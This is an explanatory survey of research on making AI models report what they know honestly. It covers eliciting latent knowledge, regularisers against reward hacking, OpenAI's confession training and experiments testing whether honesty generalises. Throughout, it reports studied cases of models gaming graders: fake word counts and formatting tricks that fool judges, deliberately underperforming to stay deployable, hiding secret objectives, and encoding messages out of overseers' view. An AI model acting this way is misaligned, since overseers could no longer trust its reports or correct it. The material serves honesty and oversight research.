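The simulator has to contain a model of a person, including how each belief affects the others. The translator only needs a definition for each concept, such as which of the predictor's variables correspond to "the diamond is in the room". A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. Two common versions are weight decay, which keeps the model's internal numbers small, and early stopping, which ends training before the model can learn anything complex. Developers could also train a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question,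 because the translator would then need only a few definitions while the simulator would still need most of its model of a person.

However, the complexity of simulating a person depends only on the person, while the complexity of translation grows with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translator can count the ones shaped like people. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the translator needs longer and longer instructions for recognising a person, and eventually these become more complicated than the simulator.

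Christiano and colleagues didn't think a predictor would work at the level of physical fields, but they found it plausible that translating the internal state of existing neural networks is already quite complicated. In the code-review example, a model might represent the paging function as thousands of small changes in a computer's memory. Translating those into "it drops the last result" could be complicated, while imitating the engineer would be as easy as before.

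### Penalising computation time

Even to answer one question, the simulator has to work through everything the person would infer from the video, while the translator can look up a result the predictor has already computed. Penalising the reporter's computation might therefore favour honesty, and the advantage could grow with the predictor, which would have computed more results for the translator to reuse.

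This fails if the person's reasoning is easy to reproduce on the training questions. Reproducing it then takes a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to read a great many variables in a predictor that has, say, 10 trillion of them. Some inferences are too hard for any reporter to reproduce with little computation, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message. But the translator might also fail on those questions, in which case they wouldn't distinguish it from a reporter that reproduces the person's reasoning.

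Developers would need a set of questions that take a lot of computation to answer by simulating a person but little to answer by looking up the truth. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a set exists, and considered this penalty much more promising than the one on complexity.

### Penalising dependence on late results

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A reporter that relies on the video is suspect, because an honest one could use the earlier results about the diamond itself. Developers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's results to read, and penalise it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

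Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person would notice.

The counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the thief controls the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it knows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If that shortcut saves any computation in training without causing errors there, the penalty favours a reporter that will miss this theft.

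The team also considered combining a time penalty with a consistency check across inputs. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably simulating a person. To avoid suspicion, a simulator would have to consider how its answer fits with its answers about many other break-ins, and this extra work might make honesty the fastest way to pass. But people have to be able to apply the checks, so the time needed to satisfy them may not grow with the predictor, while the time needed for honest translation does. For a complicated enough predictor, looking consistent could again be faster than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues called this argument far from watertight.

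### Rewarding answers that vary

In the prize contest the following year, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Two break-ins could produce exactly the same video even if the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it and hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer for both because it only uses what a person could see, while the translator gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward a reporter when its answers are hard to predict from the video, or when they change with the predictor's internal state.

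A simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It might report that the diamond is safe in one case and missing in the other, regardless of where the diamond actually is. The Alignment Research Center had already published a counterexample of this kind, so it gave the best of these entries only an honourable mention.

Entries that rewarded useful variation did better. In these, a second AI uses the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets more reward when its answers help. Random answers would be hard to use. But the reporter can help the second AI without telling people the truth, for instance by hiding a code in its choice of words. Limiting it to short, fixed answers prevents it from using word choice this way, but it could still send a code through answers people can't check, such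 as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Another entry trains a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, and penalises each reporter for differing from the one before. The earliest predictor might be so simple that honesty is the easiest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small change. The centre compared this with a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained early on to be honest will stay that way because switching would take larger updates. Its counterexample was a predictor that starts modelling the world in an entirely new way. The honest reporter then needs a whole new translation, and adding a simulator for just the new part may be easier.

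### Christiano's two-headed model

An earlier proposal by Christiano starts from his worry that the simulator is the simpler policy, because it can reuse the AI's existing model of people. (In the vault, the reporter had to supply the model of a person itself, which is why simplicity at first seemed to favour honesty.)

He supposed that the picture of the world takes a trillion bits to describe, that the simulator's way of answering takes another 1,000, and that the honest way takes another 10,000. The honest model then needs 9,000 more bits than the simulator, and even perfect labels can't make up the difference.

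His remedy is a single model with two "heads", or ways of producing an answer, that share one picture of the world. One head is meant to answer honestly and the other to predict what the labeller will answer. Developers collect questions that the labeller got right and require the heads to agree on them. In the idealised version, they specify the model in two stages:

first stage = half the world model + both heads = ½ trillion + 11,000 bits

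second stage = the other half, given that the heads agree = ½ trillion − 10,000 bits

total = 1 trillion + 1,000 bits

The second stage saves bits because the honest head already determines what a phrase like "drops the last result" means, even though the first stage leaves out everything about how people answer questions. An engineer filled in at random would almost never use words that way. Suppose only one in 2^10,000 would. Requiring the heads to agree rules out all the others, so the description of the engineer can be 10,000 bits shorter.

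The total description length now equals that of the simulator alone. An ordinary model would describe people and derive language from them without any additional description, whereas this one describes language and uses it to shorten the description of people. Christiano thought the method could at most remove the simulator's advantage, because the saving can't exceed the description length of the honest head.

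To break the resulting tie, he used two labelling processes. In the simple one, the engineer reads the code and gives a verdict. In the careful one, the engineer also has AI assistants, other people's opinions and every record available. A small dataset contains only questions that the simple process got right, and the two heads have to agree on those. A larger dataset adds questions that the simple process got wrong and the careful process got right, perhaps a tenth as many as the small dataset contains. The first head, which gives the model's answers, has to fit the whole larger dataset.

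Christiano supposed that predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits. The table shows how many bits each pair of heads would require in addition to the world model.

| First head | Second head | Cost of the heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts careful labels | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
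| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts simple labels | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Predicts simple labels | Any | | | Ruled out by the larger dataset |

The pair that needs the fewest bits has an honest first head. It needs 1,000 fewer bits than a model that uses the careful prediction for both heads, a margin that about 150 predictable errors in the careful labels would use up at 6.6 bits each. The result also depends on the fifth row's assumption that requiring predictions of the simple and careful labels to agree saves few bits. They would often agree anyway, because the careful process usually just confirms the engineer's verdict. If requiring agreement saved more than 1,000 bits, that pair could need the fewest bits instead.

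These calculations treat training as a search through possible programs in which shorter ones are more likely, which is not how gradient descent works. Christiano's practical version replaces length with the squared distance between the model's parameters and their starting values, and adds a penalty when the heads disagree. One reader doubted that a given distance corresponds to the same number of bits in every direction, and another replied that researchers usually settle such conversion factors by trial and error. The figures of 1,000 and 10,000 therefore do not indicate how strongly real training would favour either policy.

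### Problems with the two heads

Evan Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and listed its problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The most serious is that a model can use the agreement check to test something other than agreement. The method counts fewer bits against a model for any demanding condition that its two stages satisfy together, so the check could instead require the world model to predict one half of every training input from the other half. That condition is so demanding that it could determine most of the world model, including how people use language. Agreement between the heads would then reduce the count by almost nothing more, which would not offset the honest head's 10,000 bits.

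Hubinger thought this was probably fatal to the original version. His most promising fix was to check agreement on every possible input, so that the condition no longer reveals anything about the training data. But no real engineer gives sensible answers to every possible question, so the model now needs a test for which questions the engineer should understand. A model could then represent the engineer as understanding nothing, and the heads would never have to agree. Hubinger called this "rocks for brains" and considered it essentially fatal to the revised version. Developers might avoid this problem if they could define a set of basic factual questions without referring to the engineer.

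He was more hopeful about the other problems:

- **Splitting the model.** Dividing the description into two stages may cost extra bits. This depends on how training penalises size, and a model that could grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size, might avoid it.
- **Overlapping savings.** A model can also save bits by requiring its beliefs to be free of contradictions. If that already reveals much about language, agreement between the heads saves less. Applying the conditions one after another might help, though Hubinger hadn't worked this out fully.
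- **Testing understanding.** The test for what the engineer should understand may take many bits to specify. Hubinger suspected that a simple version exists.
- **Avoiding difficult events.** A model can make agreement easier by describing people who never get into complicated situations. For example, nobody knows how a million-year-old person would answer questions, so the model could describe people who never choose to live that long. A change to the training procedure makes this less profitable, but only by a factor of two.

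Christiano soon described another case that the method probably doesn't handle, in which the AI's concepts are so different from ours that an honest head needs a complicated map between the two. The AI could instead predict what people will see and infer from that what they will believe, as the human simulator does in the vault. The two-headed method helps only if specifying the map also reveals a lot about how people think, and he saw no particular reason to expect that.

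### Staying close to an honest starting model

Developers already use a regulariser that could favour honesty when the starting model is honest. In RLHF, they often penalise the model for moving away from the version that training began with. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the same answers:

objective = reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

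A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form. For any question on which a lie earns more than the truth:

odds of lying after training = odds of lying before × e^(extra reward for the lie / β)

Suppose the starting model lies about a broken function once for every thousand times it tells the truth, and the engineer's mistake gives the lie 1 extra point of reward. With β at 0.5, the trained model lies less than 1% of the time. With β at 0.1, it lies about 96% of the time. Halving the extra reward has the same effect as doubling β, so shrinking the honesty gap and strengthening the regulariser reinforce each other.

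Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured this effect in training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. Simulated labellers usually preferred the deceptive reply unless an automated lie detector flagged it. Cundy and Gleave then used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with rewards based on those preferences.

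When the detector caught about 70% of the lies, the outcome depended largely on the strength of the KL penalty. With a weak penalty, roughly 90% of the trained model's replies were lies that the detector missed. That share fell towards zero as the penalty increased. When the detector caught about 90% of the lies, the penalty mattered much less. It made no significant difference under direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of paired answers rather than from answers the model generates during training.

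This is fairly direct evidence about honesty, because a reply counted as deceptive only if it contradicted information the model had read earlier in the conversation. However, the labellers followed a fixed rule and had no real misconceptions, and the starting model had already been through training that encourages honesty. A KL penalty would preserve a labeller simulator just as well as an honest policy, much as the confidence loss preserves whichever policy the model already has. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such strong penalties are practical for the most advanced models, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

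Another common adjustment, resetting the reference, could gradually remove the protection. Because a KL penalty limits how much a model can learn, developers sometimes make the current model the new reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in theory, the best policy after several such rounds is the one a single round would produce with β divided by the number of rounds. In the example above, five rounds at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, so a model that almost never lied after the first round would lie 96% of the time after the fifth.

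### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with one that doesn't tie the model to its starting point. They argue that reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in its reward, often puts the model on a sharp peak, where small changes to it greatly reduce the reward. For example, an automated judge may give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, but mark down a slightly different answer. On a broad plateau, small changes to the model make little difference to the reward, and the reward is more likely to be accurate.

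Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises steepness:

objective = reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient shows how quickly the reward changes as the model's internal numbers change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The team estimates the effect of the penalty by changing the model slightly and calculating the gradient again. This adds little to the training time, because most of the time in this kind of training goes into writing answers. In one set-up, the penalty lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

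The table shows results for Qwen models. In the chat test, another model compared their answers with reference answers. In the maths tests, accuracy is the share of school problems they solved after training with different kinds of reward.

| Test | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 3 billion parameters (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths marked by a model, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
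| Maths marked by a model, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths marked by a fixed rule, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the maths problems before training. Training it against the model judge without regularisation nearly destroyed this ability. Unregularised models learned to add brackets and formatting tags that confused the judge, even though the judge could see the correct answer.

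Ackermann and colleagues measured win rates and accuracy, not honesty. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model reports more of what it knows. A model that uses brackets to confuse a judge is exploiting an error in the reward, but it may not know the right answer.

The method also might not work on the engineer's misconceptions. An engineer with the leap-year misconception will approve the calendar function however the model words its review. Small changes to a simulator would therefore reduce its reward little or not at all in such cases, so it is probably in a flat region where the penalty wouldn't affect it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour flat but incorrect solutions and might then cause reward hacking, though they didn't see this happen. Their proof linking flatness to accuracy also assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete.

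### Stopping early

Early stopping is harder to assess. Ackermann and colleagues used it in all their chat experiments, so those results don't show what it achieves alone. In the weak-to-strong experiments, its benefit was also a gain in accuracy, and depended on having correct answers.

Stopping early should favour whichever policy takes less training to learn. If the model starts out honest and learns the engineer's blind spots only after many examples, a short run is safer. But if it starts with a good model of what people believe and takes a long time to learn to put its own concepts into words, a short run is more likely to produce the simulator.

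## Rewarding admissions separately from the task

The techniques described so far try to make honest answers score as well as dishonest ones, or to outweigh the difference. Researchers at OpenAI have instead tried leaving the answer's reward unchanged and rewarding honesty separately. After answering, the model writes a report, which the researchers call a confession, on whether it followed its instructions or cheated. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

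Suppose a labeller simulator approves the paging function because it predicts that the engineer will do the same, and it earns the full reward for that answer. The developers then ask for a report, and the model writes that the function shows only 19 of 20 results. The grader runs the function on 20 results, confirms the error and rewards the report. Admitting the error does not reduce the model's reward for the approval.

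### The training loop

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains the procedure, which the company used on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a frontier model at the time:

1. The model answers a prompt. In ordinary training, the reward for the answer combines correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. In some episodes, a system message (an instruction from the developers rather than the user) then asks for a report on the answer.
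3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction and objective that the answer should have satisfied, and assesses whether it satisfied each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list of objectives is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. Training applies this score only to the report.

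In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee. It then added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which made the letter look compliant. In its report, the model marked the word counts as a failed objective and wrote that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

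The grader has no answer key. If developers knew for certain that an answer had broken a rule, they could penalise the answer itself and wouldn't need a confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) see the lack of an answer key as an advantage because developers can ask for reports throughout normal training instead of only in special safety tests. The model is then less likely to learn that honesty matters only in situations that look like tests.

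### When an admission scores higher than a denial

Barak and colleagues describe a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has only a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a program written to trick the grader has a 50% chance of success. If an accepted answer earns 1 point, the average rewards are:

honest attempt = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

cheating = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Training therefore favours cheating. Once the model has cheated, it can admit this in the report or deny it. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a true admission, and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted report also earns 1 point, an admission earns a on average and a denial earns d, so honesty pays when:

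a > d

Suppose the grader is as easy to fool about reports as about answers, so d is 0.5. A model that tricked the tests can show exactly how it did so, and checking one specific claim is much easier than searching a whole program for faults, so the value of a might be 0.9. The table compares the total rewards with those under a scheme in which an admission forfeits the answer's reward.

| Report after cheating | Separate rewards | Admission forfeits the answer's reward |
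|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Admission | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

With separate rewards, the model gets more reward by admitting what it did. If it lost the answer's reward by admitting this, a would have to exceed d + 0.5 for the admission to still be worthwhile, which is impossible when d is 0.5.

Neither scheme makes the model stop cheating. With separate rewards, an honest attempt followed by an equally convincing honest report would earn 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, while cheating and admitting it would earn 1.4. OpenAI presents confession as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

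### A second grader that can be wrong

The confession grader is also a labeller and can make predictable errors. A model could learn to write whatever report the grader will accept, just as it learned to give whatever verdict the engineer will accept. Barak and colleagues hypothesize that telling the truth is the easiest way to score well on the report, which depends on a being greater than d. They don't claim that their grader is impossible to fool, and they write that they wouldn't need confessions if they had such a grader.

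The condition plausibly holds for the paging function, because a single test shows whether the function is correct. It could easily fail for the leap-year function. Suppose the confession grader shares the engineer's belief that every fourth year is a leap year, and accepts 95% of reports that the function is fine but only 20% of reports that February 2100 should have 28 days. Denial then earns an average reward of 0.95, and honesty earns 0.2. Shared misconceptions caused most of the errors that remained after selection and assistance in the earlier examples, and confession has trouble with the same errors.

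One commenter on the post described a case in which honesty still earns less reward even though the grader would usually accept the truth. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the grader would notice only 0.1% of the time, but the grader has a 5% chance of misunderstanding an explanation of the tampering and marking the report down. Omitting the tampering earns 0.999 on average, while explaining it earns 0.95. The model would therefore earn the most by confessing a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering.

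The commenter suggested a large bonus, b, for the worst thing that a report accurately admits. The condition then becomes:

a × (1 + b) > d

In the tampering example, any bonus above about 0.05 points would be enough. If the grader understood only one explanation in five, the bonus would have to be about 4 points.

The OpenAI researchers replied that they were exploring ways to give the grader more computing time than the model it grades, and were adding a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering or judgement calls. They also argued that a model which can't predict perfectly what the grader will miss is safer if it admits everything. This argument is convincing when the grader often catches omissions. When it catches one in a thousand, the penalty would need to be about 49 points to outweigh a 5% risk of misunderstanding. More computing time seems the more promising change, because it could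 both raise a and lower d.

Another suggestion from the same discussion was to build tasks with a known way to cheat, so that the grader can check reports against it. A false denial would then almost never succeed. However, the resulting honesty might not carry over to tasks where nobody knows what the cheating looks like, and a capable model might recognise the planted cases.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

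OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from its training and were designed to provoke cheating, scheming, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones with no violation, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess is higher. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, the model confessed at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 evaluations.

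Five of the evaluations concerned invented facts. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%. In another 11%, it confessed to an invention that had not happened. It therefore admitted about 93% of its inventions, but more than a fifth of its admissions were false. (The four published shares add up to only 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.)

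The experiment most relevant to the honesty gap used a deliberately weak grader to score both the answers and the reports. The tasks specified the number of words in each sentence, as in the chef's letter, and the grader was bad at counting. As the model learned tricks such as writing false word counts, the grader caught fewer of its failures, but the share of failures that the model confessed in its reports rose to nearly 100%.

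This matches what the condition predicts when a grader can confirm a problem it can't find on its own. Word counts are an unusually favourable case, though, because a recount would correct any misconception about them. The researchers also did not repeat the training without the confession reward, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from that reward.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's reports from before and after training. The reports changed little when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, the reports after training more often gave the misbehaviour as the reason for a failed objective, and less often expressed doubt about whether it had happened.

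The exception was a test in which the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a motive to answer badly on purpose. Its reports on this test appeared to get worse with training. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not mention that it was trying to stay below the limit. Similarly, a labeller simulator would admit that the function is broken but not that it approved the function to please the engineer. Its report would be enough to correct the label, but would leave out the habit that produced the error.

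### Correcting lies or creating an honest channel

Sam Marks, a co-author of the paper by Wang and colleagues, gives two reasons this sort of training might work. It might teach the model to tell the truth in training situations where it would otherwise have lied. Or it might create an output channel that the model uses only for honesty. Models sometimes write openly in their private reasoning about cheating that their answers conceal, and Marks attributes this to the different training pressures on the two kinds of text. A report that is designed never to be rewarded for pleasing a user might develop in the same way. It would draw on everything the model knows, but without the model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

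The evidence for correcting lies is better. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used ordinary supervised training to teach OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They generated 385 school-level questions and wrote a right and a wrong answer to each, making 770 examples. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The training covered both the answer and the honest reply, so the model learned to give wrong answers half the time and then to admit them.

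They tested the model in a very different setting. In tasks of 20 to 150 turns, it received a hidden objective as well as the user's request, along with instructions to keep the objective secret. For example, while booking travel to a conference, it had to choose only American Airlines flights even though they were far more expensive. The team then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, and measured the replies with an F1 score. Precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted:

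F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original model always denied having a hidden objective, so it scored 0. The retrained model averaged 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs without a hidden objective. A fixed series of four questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details of each objective from the retrained model, and none from the original. On three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning did not reduce the share of true details it revealed.

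In one variation, the team trained the model only on the admissions, showing it the wrong answers without training it to give them. This model revealed no details on any task. Other tests suggest that the training had almost nothing to correct, because GPT-4.1 already judged its earlier answers correctly 99% of the time on this kind of question. Teaching it to give wrong answers, without the admissions, lowered that figure to 72%. Training in honesty spread to new situations when the model would otherwise have been dishonest, as Marks's first explanation would predict.

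The other variation used expert-level questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when the admissions in the training data followed the true answers, but much of it returned when they followed the model's own mistaken beliefs. A model that believes its wrong answer can only "admit" the error by saying something it doesn't believe. This suggests that in confession training, a grader's corrections could weaken honesty if the model disagrees with them, even when the corrections are right.

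The experiment has a confound, because the model had to disobey an instruction to confess. On a separate test where developers' and users' instructions conflicted, the model followed the developers 61% of the time after the training, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience to developers probably contributed to the confessions but was unlikely to be the main cause. The model's hidden objectives were also stated in its prompt, and objectives that a model picks up during training may be harder to draw out. The retrained model pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully as before.

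The 2026 follow-up *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* trained models to call a reporting tool whenever they acted deceptively. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, this significantly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded undetected.

Attempts to create an honest channel have been less successful. Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer honestly when a special tag switched on an "honest-only" mode. To keep this mode separate from the model's usual behaviour, they tried giving it a distinctive style, with third-person statements full of ASCII art, and training the model to lie in its usual mode. None of these versions clearly did better than training the model to be more honest in general. The model still sometimes lied in the honest-only mode. The two modes were also not really separate, because honesty training in the honest-only mode made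 the model's ordinary answers more honest too.

Marks doubts that OpenAI's results demonstrate an honest channel either. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before confession training, and the researchers' error analysis found no deliberate omissions before or after it, so the training may have made the reports more thorough rather than more honest. The OpenAI researchers accept this possibility but point to the weak-grader experiment as better evidence, because the model had learned to deceive the grader in its answers and still confessed.

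### What a model cannot confess

A model can't report an error it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This limits how useful confessions are for finding bugs, but it matters less for the honesty gap, which comes only from errors the model recognises.

A harder case is a model that has the relevant information but doesn't use it in its report. A labeller simulator that approves tidy code out of habit might approve buggy code and sincerely report that the approval was correct, even if it could write a test that exposes the bug. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a model can learn from examples to pursue an objective without being able to describe it.

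A confession's contents also depend on what the developers ask. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer the developers' questions honestly and leave out problems they never thought to ask about. A monitor that reads the model's private reasoning could catch some of these problems. In many of the team's preliminary tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning.

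In the code-review example, a model might treat its task as predicting the engineer's verdict. It could then approve a broken function and truthfully report that it had followed its instructions. Developers could add a question to the report about whether the function really works, but this repeats the original question, and the reward for answering it depends on the confession grader's judgment.

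Confessions don't change the honesty gap in the answers unless developers act on them. If honest reports exposed 1,600 of the 2,000 predictable errors in the first worked example, developers could correct those labels and reduce the gap from 13,300 bits to about 2,700. Later training would no longer reward false approvals of those functions, so admitting the errors would reduce the model's later reward. Ordinary training probably wouldn't connect a confession in one episode with a corrected label in another, but a model that understood the process could work out that staying silent would protect its reward.

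## Testing whether honesty extends to questions nobody can check

Developers who use any of these techniques need to know whether it made the model honest or only made it look honest. They can't tell from its accuracy on marked questions, because an honest model and a labeller simulator give different answers only where the labeller is wrong, and developers usually don't know the truth there either. Researchers therefore build small versions of the problem in which they know the right answers and a simulated labeller does not.

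### How such a test works

For code review, a test could go like this:

1. The experimenters collect a few thousand functions whose behaviour they have established, including some that give February 2100 a 29th day.
2. They write a simulated labeller with the engineer's misconception, such as a program that approves any function in which every fourth year is a leap year.
3. They check that the model knows better, for example by asking it to write a test that exposes the bug.
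4. They train the model on the simulated labeller's verdicts, using the technique they want to study. The technique has no access to the true answers.
5. They ask the model about new functions that the simulated labeller would get wrong. An honest model answers "incorrect", and a labeller simulator answers "correct".

Without the third step, a wrong answer at the end might come from a model that never learned the rule about century years. The experimenters also need two models for comparison, one trained on the same labels without the technique and one trained on the true answers. They can then calculate how much of the gap between these two the technique closes, much as in the weak-to-strong experiments.

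### Christiano's proposal

Christiano proposed experiments of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). His example was a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text without a large set of translations. People who speak no French want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and about word meanings against a dictionary, but not its answers about whether a speaker sounds angry or sad.

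The experimenters train the model on grammar and word meanings, then ask it about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers, who did not mark tone during training, then judge whether the model's answers reflect what it learned. Because tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano preferred to compare two models on the same subject, one trained on it and one not.

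He wanted only three to five categories, although machine learning usually generalises better from thousands. The real problem also has few categories: questions people can answer quickly, questions they can answer with careful thought, questions where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and questions they never get right. A model has to make the last jump between categories after practising on only two or three others.

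Christiano guessed that training on two categories alone would not work. He was more hopeful about also rewarding plausible answers in the category nobody can check. A person who speaks no French can still tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. Such checks would rule out irrelevant answers and leave models that either tell the truth or bluff convincingly. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

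A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%, and worried that training for plausibility would hide the problem, because a completely honest model, a coherent but often wrong one, and every model in between would pass the checks equally well. Christiano replied that staying coherent under every kind of questioning takes a lot of work, including understanding what the words mean to people. He thought few policies would manage it, and that telling the truth might be the easiest of them to learn. They agreed that a negative result would count against relying on generalisation, but not against giving labellers better help.

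In experiments by Wen and colleagues, models became more convincing without becoming more correct, which supports the commenter's worry. However, the evaluators had only minutes for each answer, and Christiano had much more demanding checks in mind.

He also thought his own example might make honesty unusually easy, because the text that language models learn from contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing bluffs about it. A harder test would use a model that plays a game such as StarCraft but has read nothing about it. He also did not expect a model of GPT-3's ability to become a labeller simulator, so early failures would probably have simpler causes.

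### Models with two characters

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment close to this design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, with two invented characters in place of the labellers. They trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 models. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob believes that a region's most populous city is its capital. He also accepts 23 + 45 = 78, because he adds one to the first digit of a sum.

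The team then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. A detector trained only on Alice's questions could learn to find either the truth or whatever the model is about to answer, because the two are the same for Alice, though not for Bob. The hardest version of the test trained detectors on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

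The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On Bob's hard questions, detectors that followed Bob's answers averaged 0.53. Detectors trained on correct labels for Alice averaged 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's, recovering about 75% of the difference between 0.53 and 0.87. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

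The models therefore still represented the truth in a usable form while answering as Bob. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions could also flag when a model was answering hard questions as Bob, with an AUROC of about 0.95.

CCS, the label-free search for a consistent internal signal, recovered 54% of the difference when the team trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. That is a serious drawback, since the appeal of an unsupervised method is that developers can use it on questions nobody can label. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, the share it recovered fell from 67% to about zero when the team asked the questions in ten or more styles instead of one.

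The set-up favours the detectors in two ways. The models were trained on correct labels for Alice, which rewarded them for keeping track of the truth, whereas a model trained only on the engineer's verdicts gets no such labels. Also, the questions in several of the sets are literally worded as whether Bob "thinks" something. If Bob wrongly thinks that New York City is the capital of New York State, "yes" is the honest answer.

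Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later removed the second problem, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, by giving a model something to hide. They trained it to describe a secret word without ever saying it, using training data and prompts that never contained the word. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity, though a single word is much less to uncover than an engineer's blind spots.

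### Three conditions that make the test harder

Canavan and colleagues argued that most test sets make easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods look better than they are. In many test sets, no feature stands out to the model more than truth, about half the statements are true, and every question has a definite answer. Real problems may have none of these properties, so the team built datasets that each lacked one of them.

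They used versions of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Each method had to judge whether a statement was true without writing out any reasoning. The main methods were:

- asking the model directly;
- showing the model its own earlier labels, the cheaper alternative to Internal Coherence Maximization;
- CCS;
- a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the model's activity differs most between the "true" and "false" versions of each statement;
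- an easy-to-hard detector, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

The team also trained detectors on correct labels to find out how well a detector could do on each task. As in the original CCS experiments, they used the correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised detector's scale meant "true".

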